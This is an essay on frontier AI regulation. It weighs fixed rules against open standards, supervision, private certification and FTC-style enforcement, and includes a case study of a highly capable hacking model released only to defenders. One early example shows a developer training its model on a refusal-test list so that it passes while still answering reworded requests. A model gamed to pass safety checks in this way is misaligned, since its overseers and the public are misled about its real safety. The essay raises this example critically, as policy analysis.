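Frontier AI meets all of Braithwaite's conditions. Suppose a rule requires a model to refuse at least 99% of 1,000 listed requests for help with dangerous pathogens. A developer trains its model on the list and passes, but the model still answers when a user rewords a request. The developer has complied with the rule but done little about the danger. The regulator then adds 10,000 rewordings, and the developer trains on those. Next the regulator forbids training on the test requests, and lawyers argue about whether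 that covers similar requests written by another company. After a few rounds the law is much longer and less clear, even though everyone involved understood from the start what it meant not to release a model that readily helps people make pathogens.

A regulator could avoid some of this by keeping the questions secret and changing them often. A principle also gives certainty only if the people who apply it mostly agree on what it means. Tax officials and large companies can develop a shared understanding because they deal with each other every year, but two juries that hear AI cases ten years apart will not. Braithwaite's argument therefore supports open standards applied by a regular enforcer better than open standards applied through occasional lawsuits.

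Rules can also miss their target without anyone trying to evade them. Ball's essay described Evo, a biological model trained on DNA that can propose whole genomes for simple organisms. Its developers used too little computing power to reach the threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. If the aim was to watch models that might help someone design a pathogen, the threshold was under-inclusive. (The ageing of such thresholds is a problem in itself.)

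One threshold in Anthropic's safety framework is a good example of over-inclusiveness. It covers models that could "significantly help" capable groups create new biological or chemical weapons far deadlier than COVID-19. Anthropic conceded that many existing models already cross it on a very literal reading, simply because they make scientists more productive. The company instead applied the threshold according to its purpose, and expected to reword it. That was sensible, but a company that may reinterpret its own limits can also do so when a limit is merely inconvenient. A court or agency interpreting the same words would at least be independent of the company.

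### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

The hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, the model that proved too capable for Anthropic's tests to measure, shows how rules and a standard of reasonable care might each deal with a new capability. Anthropic made an early version available to its staff on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour internal review of whether the model might damage the company's systems, the first such review it had held. Testing showed that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. According to Anthropic, it found thousands of serious ones.

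President Biden's 2023 executive order listed the automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws among the risks of very large models, and it required developers to report their safety test results. But it did not say how much hacking ability should stop a release, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. If Congress had used the hacking exercises available in 2023 to set a limit low enough to seem cautious, ordinary coding assistants would probably have exceeded it long before 2026, and the rule would have blocked useful products. If Congress had instead banned only models that could do what Mythos Preview did, it would have needed a test for an ability no model then had.

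The drafters would also have had to decide what the limit prohibited. A ban on all use above the limit would have kept the model from the people who repair operating systems and browsers. Banning only public release would not have covered the six weeks of internal use before the public announcement on April 7. Anthropic reported that its staff were using the model heavily for coding and other work, so an accident inside the company was possible well before any customer had access.

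The reasonable care standard gives a fairly clear answer to the main question. Suppose a three-month delay in public release would cost the developer $500 million in lost sales, and criminals using the model could do $100 billion in damage. Under the Hand formula, the developer must wait if waiting lowers the probability of that damage by more than 1 in 200. Nobody can estimate such a probability with much confidence for a man-made epidemic, but here the developer's own tests had found thousands of usable flaws. A jury could easily decide that an immediate public release would be careless, especially since the developer could let defenders use the model first.

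The formula does not, however, settle details such as how many companies should have had access, how long they needed to repair their software, or whether 24 hours was enough for the internal review. If a developer had asked its lawyers these questions in March 2026, the lawyers could only have guessed at the answers.

Anthropic did roughly what reasonable care seems to require by giving the model to a small number of partners for defensive work and withholding it from general sale. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes the resulting consortium, Project Glasswing, which included Amazon Web Services and aimed to strengthen existing software against such attacks. Anthropic stated that its safety framework, which it had revised that February, had not required the decision. Under the framework, Anthropic assessed risks from biological and chemical weapons, misaligned models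 and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. So even a company writing its own rules, with full knowledge of its own models, had not written one that required its most important safety decision of the year.

This is good evidence that fixed rules miss things, but weaker evidence that the duty of care works. Anthropic attributed the decision to its test results. Ramakrishnan suggests that exposure to lawsuits may be one reason developers take such risks seriously, but the same exposure might not have stopped a less cautious company from releasing the model. Anthropic found it "alarming" that the world was heading toward superhuman systems without stronger safety mechanisms across the industry.

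The framework's written requirements did have one advantage, which was that they made it easier for outsiders to argue that Anthropic had broken them. One requirement was to publish a discussion of the risks when a model was significantly more capable than its predecessors. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argued that the company had missed its own deadline, which an outsider could do by comparing dates with the text of the policy. Arguing that Anthropic had been careless would have required evidence about tests and safeguards that only the company had.

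Supporters of rules can also reply that rules can be updated. A legislature could require testing and let an agency revise the tests, or refer to NIST's current technical standards, as Ball suggested. Dickinson doubts that agencies would keep up. Required analyses, internal reviews and the expectation of lawsuits have slowed American rulemaking so much that a rule may be out of date when it takes effect. An ordinary rulemaking could not have dealt with Mythos Preview in six weeks, though an agency with the power to issue temporary orders might have. A court could not have heard a negligence claim until somebody had used the model in an attack.

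## The case for standards that regulators make specific before harm occurs

Congress could pass a law as general as "take reasonable care", and an agency could make it specific before a catastrophe occurs. Suppose a statute requires developers to keep the risk of catastrophic harm from their models "acceptable", and an expert agency enforces it. The agency publishes guidance that developers should test whether a model helps novices do dangerous biology. It refuses one developer's application for approval because the novices in its trial had only an afternoon with the model. It fines another developer that ran no trial, although nobody has been hurt. After a few years, a newcomer can read the guidance and the decisions and know roughly what "acceptable" means, so the standard has become, in Kaplow's terms, something close to a rule.

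Nuclear and aviation regulators work partly in this way, and the European Union's Code of Practice adds detail to a general AI law.

### From principles to rules

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) make the most detailed argument for this approach to AI in *From Principles to Rules*. They call open standards "principles" and place them on a spectrum of specificity. A law at one end might require only that frontier systems be "safe and secure", while one at the other end might name the exact protocol for testing them. Lawmakers can choose how specific to make each requirement and change that choice later.

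Schuett and colleagues ask how much detail each requirement should have at most, and who should add it. A precise rule makes sense if people understand the risk and know what conduct would reduce it. A need for legal certainty, or a conflict between developers' interests and the public's, can also favor precision. Whoever adds the detail should have the expertise and information to do so, be able to update the requirement quickly, and share the public's aims. A regulator might hesitate to leave the details to an industry-dominated technical standards body, especially if the regulator could not take the job back.

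They applied these questions to nine safety practices from a 2023 British government paper, and stressed that they were unsure of the exact placings.

| Practice | How specific for now | Who should add the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Fairly open | Developers, while the regulator oversees them |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Fairly open | Developers |
| Reporting information about models | Quite specific | The regulator |
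| Security, including protection of model weights | In between | The regulator and technical standards bodies, with help from national security experts |
| Channels for reporting vulnerabilities | Specific for ordinary software flaws, more open for flaws peculiar to AI | The regulator for ordinary flaws; technical standards bodies and developers do more for AI flaws |
| Identifying AI-generated material | Fairly specific | Technical standards bodies, drawing on developers' expertise |
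| Research on risks | Fairly open | Government outlines the topics; researchers choose the methods |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Quite open | Technical standards bodies set goals, not methods |
| Controls on training data | Quite open | Technical standards bodies can recommend practices but may lack access to the data |

Schuett and colleagues would leave some requirements open, including how developers test for dangerous capabilities. A tester has to draw out everything a model can do, using better prompts, extra tools or further training. The best method varies from model to model, and the developer's own staff usually know most about what works on theirs. If a law prescribed one method, a dangerous model might look safe because the method suited it badly. Schuett and colleagues would therefore require only "adequate" testing. At most, they would have the law name the kinds of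 capability to test for, require outside testers and require developers to consider the results in release decisions.

Reporting is different because governments already know roughly what information they want, regulators routinely collect information, and developers have commercial reasons to disclose too little. A developer told to report "significant" results might decide that an embarrassing one was not significant. If the regulator asks for the score on every test, the developer has less room to leave that result out.

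Security falls in between. Researchers are still working out which attacks are specific to AI and which defenses work. But national security agencies know a lot about foreign spies, including classified information that developers may not have.

Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with open-ended duties, having regulators and outside experts closely monitor how developers meet them, and urgently building the regulator's expertise. Before releasing a model, a developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough. The regulator would need the power to investigate and order changes, and might keep staff in developers' offices. The requirements would become more like rules as good practice emerged. Without close oversight, this approach would in effect let developers decide for themselves what is safe.

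### When detailed rules would be better sooner

The recommendations rest on seven assumptions:

1. People understand the risks poorly, and the risks change quickly.
2. Many safety practices are still immature.
3. Developers are in the best position to improve those practices.
4. Developers' interests differ from the public's.
5. Regulators have limited expertise and information.
6. Regulators can judge a developer's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules.
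7. Developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

Detailed rules would make sense sooner if researchers understood the risks and agreed on the safeguards, or if universities could improve the safeguards as effectively as companies can. They would also make sense sooner if regulators knew enough to write good rules, or if developers could not cope with the uncertainty. It is less clear whether distrust of companies favors detailed rules because, as Schuett and colleagues concede, a company that cannot be trusted to interpret an open duty may also look for loopholes in a precise one.

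The whole approach depends on the sixth assumption, because a regulator that cannot judge a safety case cannot oversee an open duty. If that assumption is false, a crude rule that is easy to check, such as a cap on computing power, might be safer, even if it blocked some harmless models.

Evidence from 2026 mostly supports the assumption that safety practices are immature, since Claude Mythos Preview became too capable for many of Anthropic's own tests. But Illinois lawmakers could still decide in advance who should check a developer, without deciding how safe a model must be. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes a statute signed on July 6 that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the statute also covers the auditor's independence, experience and access to materials.

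Regulators may find it expensive to judge developers' practices. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, investigated a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, put the cost of the investigation at $400,000 in tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for using a model, and reported that OpenAI had paid for the credits. Writing a rule that would have prevented the hack might have been even harder, so judging practices may still be the easier task. But an agency that relied on developers to fund its inquiries would be in an awkward position.

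The economist Howell (2024) argues in *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?* that AI developers are still learning what their models can do, so a regulator cannot find out everything it needs just by hiring their staff or reading their files. But the regulator can at least order a test when nobody knows the answer, which a court hearing a case years later cannot usefully do.

### Supervision

An agency that receives one report a year from a developer learns mostly what the developer chose to include. Supervision is meant to solve this problem. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, describes it as combining wide access to private information with discretion to act on it. It is modeled on banking, where supervisors can read internal documents, interview employees at any level, examine new products before launch and require changes.

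*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay that builds on Wills's work, gives an example of a question bank supervisors ask: "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" A standard form is unlikely to include that question, and the answer may reveal more than the form. Supervisors usually look first at whether a company manages its risks well, and examine the underlying data if something seems wrong.

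For AI, Wills suggests a law that forbids certain activities, such as training a model with computing power above a set threshold, unless the developer submits to supervision. The supervisors might begin by spreading good safety practices among developers. If they found a serious danger, they could delay a release, require changes to the model or, in extreme cases, revoke a license.

Supervisors could also oversee models that developers use only internally. When Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview, for instance, a supervisor could have asked why the company considered a 24-hour review long enough, and ordered a longer one if the answer was unconvincing.

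*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers as companies instead of regulating particular models. A company's annual spending on AI research might determine whether the rules apply to it. The rules could then cover risks that do not arise from any one model's properties, such as an employee sabotaging a safety system.

The main objection is that supervisors have wide discretion and outsiders can see little of how they use it. They decide what to investigate, what to tolerate and often what to punish, and they promise confidentiality so that companies will speak frankly. Two developers could receive different answers to the same question without knowing it. Secrecy also slows the development of precedent, because a private warning guides only the company that receives it. Supervisors could reduce this problem by publishing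 their reasoning with the commercial details removed.

Capture is a related danger. Developers can offer supervisors much higher salaries than the government does, and supervisors who work with a company's staff every day may come to share their views. Wills's remedies include moving supervisors between companies at least every five years, making them wait several years before working for a company they supervised, and examining the same issue at several companies at once. Rotation helps less when there are only a handful of companies. In a longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that governments should use supervision only where no other form of regulation is adequate, and that frontier AI meets that test.

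### Private governance

Another way to find expertise is to let approved private bodies set the requirements and check that developers meet them. Ball (2025) proposed in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a government commission should license several such bodies. A developer could choose one, meet its technical standards and accept a yearly audit. In return, nobody could sue the developer over harm that other people caused by misusing its models. The protection would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, and it would not apply if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

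Ball hopes that competition between the bodies will hold down costs and produce better methods, such as AI systems that write new tests. But competition could also reward the most lenient body. Ball answers that the commission could revoke the license of a body that ignored violations, and every developer it had certified would lose protection. A careful developer would therefore have a reason to avoid a body known for certifying careless ones. Ball admits that this is a blunt penalty. The commission might hesitate to use it, since it would expose careful companies to lawsuits over someone else's failure.

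The private bodies would be as open to capture as supervisors are, since much of their expertise would have to come from the industry. Ball suggests requiring staff to sell their financial interests in developers and limiting the share of staff who have worked in the industry.

The protection from lawsuits is a bigger problem for catastrophic harm. If a lax body certified a developer and a terrorist used the developer's model to start an epidemic, the victims might have no claim against the developer. The victims of a smaller disaster might have no claim either, even if the developer could afford to pay them. Ball would consider ending or weakening the protection above a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage.

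Several governments took up outside verification in 2026, though not always in the form Ball proposed. California's governor signed a law on how independent organizations can assess AI systems, as CIO Dive reported, and Connecticut's legislature approved a voluntary pilot program. DLA Piper describes a federal discussion draft under which the government would license and oversee the organizations that audit large developers. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, told ISE Magazine that independent verification "keeps pace with the technology instead of freezing a single test into law." Fathom campaigns for this approach, and Ball was a fellow there when he wrote his proposal.

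### The Federal Trade Commission and data security

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, has made a broad legal standard more specific without waiting for injured people to win trials. Since 1938, federal law has forbidden "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A later amendment defines a practice as unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The words "likely to cause" allow the agency to act before anyone is hurt. It can also act early against deception. In 2002, it brought a case against Microsoft for overstating the security of its Passport sign-in service, although it had found no breach.

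Most companies settled. The FTC then published a complaint listing the company's failures, such as default passwords or unencrypted files, and an order that typically required a security program and regular outside assessments for 20 years. In *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014), the law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog pointed out that more than fifteen years of enforcement had produced hardly any court decisions. But privacy lawyers studied the settlements much as other lawyers study precedents.

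A settlement binds only the company that signs it, and the company usually admits nothing. The settlements still gave other companies guidance because one agency brought the cases, published the details and treated similar failures in similar ways. A lawyer who saw the same mistake in several complaints could tell a client to fix it. Over time, "reasonable security" came to include a fairly well-known list of precautions.

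The hotel company Wyndham challenged this system after hackers broke into its computers three times in 2008 and 2009 and took card details from more than 619,000 customers. According to the FTC, one hotel's system used "micros" as both the user name and the password. Wyndham argued that the agency had never given fair notice of what security the law required. A federal appeals court rejected the argument in 2015, holding that Wyndham needed only fair notice that its conduct could fall within the statute, which called for a weighing of costs and benefits much like Hand's. The court agreed that the settlement orders did little to show what the law required, but thought the published complaints could have helped warn the company.

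In 2018, an appeals court threw out an FTC order that required LabMD, a small medical laboratory, to set up a "reasonable" security program. A file-sharing program on one of LabMD's computers had exposed a file with the personal details of 9,300 people, though the FTC had no proof that anybody had misused them. The court found that the order did not tell the company to do or stop doing anything specific, so no court could enforce it fairly. The FTC responded by writing more detailed orders, with requirements such as encryption and staff training.

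The two decisions are compatible. An agency may accuse a company of breaching an open standard, but it must specify the changes it orders the company to make. Specifying them is easier for data security than for frontier AI. Data breaches are common, many of the FTC's cases followed one, and engineers knew that default passwords were dangerous long before the agency objected to them. An AI regulator could publish its complaints as the FTC does, but it would often have to work out the right precautions itself.

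### What the regulator would need

An AI regulator would need the power to act on likely harm, as the FTC can, and to act quickly. A security firm found LabMD's file in 2008, and the appeals court did not rule until 2018. A regulator that could not delay a release while it investigated would often decide after the model was already in use. An AI regulator would also need the power to punish a first violation, which the FTC usually cannot do with a fine under its general statute.

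The agency would not need many staff. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest bank holding companies, according to *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*. With three to six American companies at the AI frontier, by the essay's count, the same ratio would mean 45 to 120 people. Finding them would be harder than paying for them, since they would need to understand the models well enough to argue with the people who built them. The agency could charge developers a compulsory fee, as bank regulators often do, to fund its own tests without depending on a developer's goodwill.

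The regulator would also need to see test results before a model's release and know which models developers were using internally. Otherwise it would have to judge each safety case on the evidence the developer chose to show it.

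## The economics of rarity in choosing between rules and standards

Detailed rules are expensive to write. Before an agency can tell developers which biological tests to run, it has to commission research, consult experts and resolve their disagreements. A standard such as "take reasonable care" costs much less to write, but developers must pay lawyers to predict what it requires, and a court must decide what it means when somebody sues. Kaplow concluded that a rule is worth the expense if the law will apply often, because lawmakers pay for the research once and everyone else saves a little each time, but that a standard is cheaper if the law will seldom apply.

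This seems to refute the case for detailed rules. As far as anyone knows, no frontier model has yet caused a catastrophe, so Congress would be paying for an elaborate rule about something that may never happen.

### Three frequencies

The choice between rules and standards depends on whether the rare thing is the conduct a law governs, the harm that conduct sometimes causes, or the cases about it that courts and agencies decide. People drive every day, crash often and sue often, so writers who call road accidents frequent hardly need to distinguish among the three.

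For frontier AI, the number of decided cases would depend heavily on what triggers a case. If six companies each released five models a year, there would be 30 releases a year and 200 in under seven years. A catastrophe might follow one release in a thousand. If cases began only when victims of a catastrophe sued, there would probably be none in those seven years, while a licensing regime that ruled on each release would decide 200.

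Kaplow's conclusion is about how often the conduct occurs. Negligence law, for example, covers a great many kinds of accidents, and most combinations of circumstances are unlikely to happen even once. A legislature that wrote a rule for each combination would waste most of its effort. Fon and Parisi, in *Codifications and the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules*, make the same point about legal issues that seldom arise and take varied forms.

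Releases of frontier models are not rare in this sense if they raise the same questions each time, such as whether the developer tested for biological misuse and protected the weights from theft. But the questions may keep changing, and a test designed for one model may be useless on the next. Each release would then be nearly one of a kind, and Kaplow's argument would favor a standard because the models vary so much, regardless of how often catastrophes happen.

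### Kaplow's model

In an appendix, Kaplow put the comparison into algebra, using these quantities:

- *k* is the extra cost of writing a rule instead of a standard.
- *c* is the extra amount each person spends on legal advice under a standard.
- *e* is the extra cost of enforcing a standard when a case arises.
- *n* is the number of people who act.
- *p* is the probability that any one of them causes a harm, which leads to a case.
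- *n̂* is the number of people who can be expected to act before the first case.

Suppose that everyone takes legal advice and behaves equally well under either kind of law, and that the first decided case turns the standard into a rule for everyone who acts later. Only the people who acted earlier have paid extra for advice, and only the first case has cost extra to decide. The rule is therefore the more expensive choice only if

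*k* > *n̂c* + *e*.

Kaplow remarked in a footnote that *n̂* is large when *p* is very small. If harm seldom occurs, a great many people act, and spend resources guessing what the law requires, before any court decides the matter. This largely resolves the puzzle, because rare conduct favors a standard, but frequent conduct that rarely causes harm favors a rule.

In an invented example, a rule costs $50 million more to write than a standard, each developer spends $1 million more on advice under the standard, and the first case costs $5 million more to decide. The first release always happens without a precedent, the second does so with probability 1 − *p*, the third with probability (1 − *p*)², and so on. The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of releases without a precedent, *n̂* = (1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ)/*p*, which includes the release that leads to the case.

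| Releases | Chance of a case at each release | Expected releases up to the first case | Chance that no case ever comes | Extra cost of the standard | Extra cost of the rule | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5% | 20 | Almost none | 25 | 50 | Standard |
| 200 | 0.1% | 181 | 82% | 182 | 50 | Rule |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10 | 99% | 10 | 50 | Standard |

In the first row, a court explains the standard after about 20 releases, and the other 180 developers benefit. In the second, there is an 82% chance that all 200 developers pay for advice and never get a precedent. Deciding a case costs 5, but a case is so unlikely here that this adds only about 1 to the expected cost. Both rows have the same number of releases, but the standard is cheaper in the first and, because harm is rarer, the rule is clearly cheaper in the second. With 200 releases, the rule and the standard cost about the same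 when each release has roughly a 1 in 45 chance of leading to a case.

The third row illustrates Kaplow's original conclusion. The harm is as rare as in the second row, but ten releases involve too few developers to justify the cost of writing a rule. At a 0.1% chance of a case, the rule becomes cheaper after about 51 releases.

Ten releases could be a realistic number for frontier AI, because only releases that happen while the rule is still useful count. At 30 releases a year, a rule that went out of date after four months would govern only ten. It would have to last about 20 months to pay for itself.

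Fon and Parisi built this kind of ageing into their model. They found that a law should be more detailed if it applies more often and less detailed if circumstances change faster. If both the frequency and the pace of change increase, as they probably have for frontier AI, the best level of detail could rise or fall. Their model also multiplies both the law's value and the cost of court decisions by a single number for how often the law applies. But developers of frontier AI may consult a law 200 times before a court applies it once. Detail is then more valuable for guiding developers than for saving judges' time.

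Another assumption behind the table is that only harm can bring a case. If developers must instead apply for approval, an agency decides a case at the first release. If it publishes a decision that settles everything, the standard costs only 6, which is 1 for the first applicant's advice plus 5 for the decision. This is much cheaper than the rule, however rare catastrophes are.

One decision would hardly make the standard clear, though. If the agency needed nine, at 6 each, the standard would cost 54 and the rule would again be slightly cheaper.

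### When the rule is wrong

The example so far assumes that lawmakers who spend the extra 50 will get the rule right. They may not, and a mistaken rule would do damage at every release until someone changed it.

In the second row of the table, the rule is about $132 million cheaper than the standard, or $660,000 per release over 200 releases. If the rule's mistakes cost more than that per release, the standard is cheaper. If three months' delay costs a developer $50 million, an average needless delay of a little over a day per release would be enough.

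Developers also make mistakes when they have to guess what a standard requires, so only the rule's additional mistakes count against it. Lawmakers can also pay to correct a rule. If each revision cost 25, half as much as the original, they could revise the rule five times and still spend slightly less than the standard's 182. The choice then depends on whether five revisions over seven years would keep up with the technology.

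The sums in the table are tiny compared with the harm. A 0.1% chance of an epidemic that does $1 trillion in damage is an expected loss of $1 billion per release. A rule that lowered the chance from 0.1% to 0.09% would reduce that loss by $100 million per release, twice what the rule cost to write. A rule that raised the chance by only 1 in 1.5 million would add about $660,000 to the expected loss per release, enough to reverse the result.

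Kaplow's inequality is thus a good way to compare a rule and a standard that would make people behave equally well. If they would behave differently, and the possible harm is this large, the cost of drafting and legal advice matters much less than whether the law makes developers more careful in the right ways, and economists can't work that out from the frequency of catastrophes.

### When developers do not find out what the law requires

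Kaplow also considered cases in which people behave differently under rules and standards. In his third case, a rule is cheap enough to look up that people learn what it requires and adjust their conduct. Advice about the standard is too expensive, so they act on their best guess. Under the standard, society saves the cost of advice but suffers from worse conduct.

For example, suppose a safeguard costs 1 and prevents expected harm of 4. A developer that read a clear rule would install it. Under a standard, the developer does not pay for advice, wrongly guesses that the safeguard is unnecessary and leaves it out, at a net loss to society of 3. With about 181 releases before the first case is over, the total loss is about 544, three times what those developers would have spent on advice. A developer might also err in the other direction and keep a safe and useful model off the market, which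 is a loss too.

This case favors a rule more strongly than any in the table, and it fits some frontier developers well. A small company that could never pay the damages from an epidemic has little reason to hire an expensive lawyer.

But it has just as little reason to obey a rule if the only penalty is damages. Kaplow's third case therefore supports a clear rule backed by inspections, since one enforced only through lawsuits may work hardly better than the standard.

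### The value of waiting

A rule may not be worth writing yet, even if it will eventually be worth having. Lawmakers cannot get back what they spend on a law that turns out to be useless, so they may prefer to wait if they expect to know more next year.

Suppose a rule costs $50 million to write, and from next year onward it is equally likely to be worth $150 million or nothing. A year of research will show which. If lawmakers write the rule now, they can expect to gain $25 million, which is the rule's expected value of $75 million minus the $50 million cost. If they wait, they will write the rule only if it turns out to be valuable, so they have a one in two chance of gaining $100 million, for an expected gain of $50 million. Waiting is better unless the rule would do at least $25 million of good in the coming year. If the catastrophe would do $100 billion in harm, the rule would do that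 much good by lowering the year's probability of catastrophe by 1 in 4,000.

Fagan and Khan's *Optimal Legal Moments and Stabilization Rules* summarizes a model by Parisi and colleagues that favors delaying a law under four conditions: lawmakers cannot recover their costs, the situation is becoming more certain, the law will be worth more later, and it would do little good at first. Frontier AI clearly meets the cost condition, and a law may well be worth more later, when models are more dangerous. It is less obvious that the situation is becoming more certain, because companies are building new models while researchers learn about existing ones.

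The condition about early benefits is the hardest to judge. A law against a rare catastrophe will appear to have done nothing in most years, though in one year it might prevent a trillion dollars of damage. Lawmakers who judge the benefit by what usually happens will always conclude that they can wait.

Fagan and Khan's model adds a reason to act sooner. In the model, a crisis may arrive at any time and becomes more likely as time passes. A law already in place makes the crisis less likely and limits the damage, and it works better if people have prepared for it. They prepare more if they expect the law soon. For example, a developer that knew a testing duty would begin in January might hire biologists in the autumn. The best date for the law is therefore earlier than it would be if preparation did not depend on timing.

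An AI company might also rush to release a model in December. Fagan and Khan assume that lawmakers and citizens want the same outcome, which is plausible for a town expecting a flood but less plausible for a company whose competitors are about to release a similar product.

How hard it is to undo a mistake also matters. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions* urges federal agencies to consider how easily they could revoke a regulation and what they might learn by postponing it. That is sensible, but it also matters how easily the regulated activity can be reversed. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

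The economists Marco Ottaviani and Abraham Wickelgren studied when regulators should rule on an activity before it starts and when they should correct it afterwards. According to Bocconi University's *When to Step in*, they favor deciding beforehand when uncertainty is high and the activity is hard to reverse, and correcting afterwards when it is easy to reverse and regulators can learn from the results. By that test, regulators have a better reason to review a model before the developer publishes its weights than before the developer offers the same model through its own website.

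Businesses can also deliberately make a decision more expensive to reverse, as merging companies do when they quickly combine their systems. An AI developer could similarly build its model into hospital software before a regulator had examined the model. But the power to reverse decisions later also has a drawback, because a company that fears reversal may abandon a useful project.

A legislature may have reasons for not acting other than waiting for better information. Gould and Van Loo (2025) argue that Congress has built-in incentives to pass too few laws against financial crises. Its members care most about the next election, while prevention imposes costs now. The companies that would bear those costs lobby against it, and uncertainty about the future makes it easier to argue that a law is unnecessary. The same reasoning applies at least as well to AI catastrophes, which have never happened.

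Waiting is worthwhile only if lawmakers learn something in the meantime, and they would learn surprisingly little from several years without a catastrophe.

### How little a clean record proves

Suppose developers release 100 frontier models and none causes a catastrophe. If the true chance were 3% per release, this would still happen about one time in 20 (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048). So at the usual 95% confidence level, the record rules out only chances above roughly 3%. If the catastrophe were an epidemic costing $1 trillion, a 3% chance would mean an expected loss of $30 billion per release, which a sensible regulator would not accept.

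More releases lower the limit, but slowly. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 releases without a catastrophe, or a century at 30 releases a year.

The record is even less useful for distinguishing between two small probabilities. Suppose a senator considers a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe per release and a 1 in 10,000 chance equally plausible. After 100 clean releases, the senator should favor the lower figure by only 52 to 48. But the expected harm is ten times larger under the higher figure, so almost all the disagreement about how much to spend on safety would remain.

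These calculations also give the record too much weight, because they treat every release as equally dangerous. If the first 90 models could not have helped anyone make a weapon, their harmlessness is almost no evidence about the risk from a ninety-first model that can.

A clean record does provide evidence against high probabilities. If the chance of a catastrophe were 5%, as in the first row of the table, a clean run of 100 would happen less than 1% of the time. But the first row is also where the standard was the better choice, because a case arrived early enough to help most developers. The longer the industry goes without a catastrophe, the less likely it is that lawsuits over catastrophes will clarify the standard in time to be useful.

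### Hidden compliance costs

Lawmakers can learn some things without waiting for a harm, such as the cost of a precaution, which a company usually knows much better than its regulator does. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) showed how a regulator can use a standard to learn this cost.

The model is general, though its main example is how much capital banks must hold. In one version, with the original numbers multiplied by 100, a precaution brings the public a benefit of 50 and costs some companies 10 and others 100. The regulator has to set one requirement for all companies without knowing what share of them have low costs.

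If the regulator must write a rule immediately, it can only use the average cost, which is 55. That is more than the benefit, so the regulator imposes no requirement and the public gains nothing.

Now suppose the regulator tells companies only to take due care, and says it will settle the details after seeing what they do. Companies with low costs assume many others have low costs too, so they expect a strict requirement and take the precaution at once. Companies with high costs expect a lenient requirement and do nothing. If more than 55% of companies took the precaution, the regulator requires it of everyone. Companies that guessed wrong pay 5 to change course. Even after those payments, the average gain is 7.6 per company.

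A regulator gains more from watching companies act when it starts out more uncertain about their costs. When Kotowski and colleagues assumed that the share of low-cost companies was probably near half, instead of equally likely to take any value, the gain fell to 4.6. This supports the common view that standards suit new technologies and explains it more precisely. Open wording makes companies act on their own estimates, and their actions reveal something about their costs.

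The regulator learns less from companies' choices when there are only a few companies. One bank among hundreds can't change the regulator's estimate by pretending that a precaution is expensive, but a very large company can. In the simplest version of the model, the regulator learns nothing from a single company's choice. If the regulator would excuse a company for skipping the precaution, even a company with low costs would skip it. If the regulator would insist on the precaution later, the company would take it now, whatever its costs, to avoid paying extra to change course.

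Kotowski and colleagues found two exceptions. A single company may reveal its costs if it can choose among many levels of care. If the cost of changing course is moderate, a standard can also work better than a rule even though the company reveals nothing at first, because a company with high costs can drop the precaution later. With perhaps six companies at the frontier, the AI industry is closer to the single-company case than to the case of hundreds of banks. A regulator should therefore be suspicious if all six tell it that a safeguard is unaffordable.

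Some precautions are also much harder to add later than others. A developer can add a filter to a finished model fairly cheaply, but if the regulator decides that dangerous biology should have been removed from the training data, the developer may have to retrain the model. The regulator might well decide that retraining is too expensive, and a developer that expects this has little reason to clean the data beforehand. Kotowski and colleagues describe the same problem with banks. When changing course is very expensive, a threat to impose a strict requirement later is not credible, and the regulator does better to announce a rule before anyone acts.

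That suggests choosing between rules and standards one precaution at a time. Lawmakers might set requirements for training data before training starts, because mistakes are hard to correct afterwards, and cover filters with a standard that the regulator makes specific later. They could also combine the two for a single precaution, as Kotowski and colleagues propose. A rule would prohibit the lowest level of care, such as releasing a model with no biological testing, and the regulator would decide how much more to require after seeing what developers did.

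The regulator in this model has to see what companies do before any harm occurs, which a supervisor could do but a court usually could not. Kotowski and colleagues also assume that the regulator knows how much good the precaution does. They admit that this may be a formidable requirement, and for catastrophic risk it certainly is. But the regulator may not need an exact figure. If it is confident that a safeguard prevents at least 1,000 of expected harm, it can require the safeguard without finding out whether it costs a company 10 or 100. Hidden costs matter only when they are closer to the benefit.

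## Whether lawsuits can supply precedent before a catastrophe

People sue over smaller injuries as well as catastrophes, and some have begun to sue over harms that have not happened yet. Courts may therefore have useful questions to decide before the first catastrophe, contrary to the assumption behind the case for detailed rules. If developers could learn enough about reasonable care from those suits, lawmakers would have less need to define it in advance.

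### The chatbot suits

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024. The company argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech and that software is not a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the main claims on either ground. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, the judge focused on what the software does and how the company designed it, as courts had already done with social media apps.

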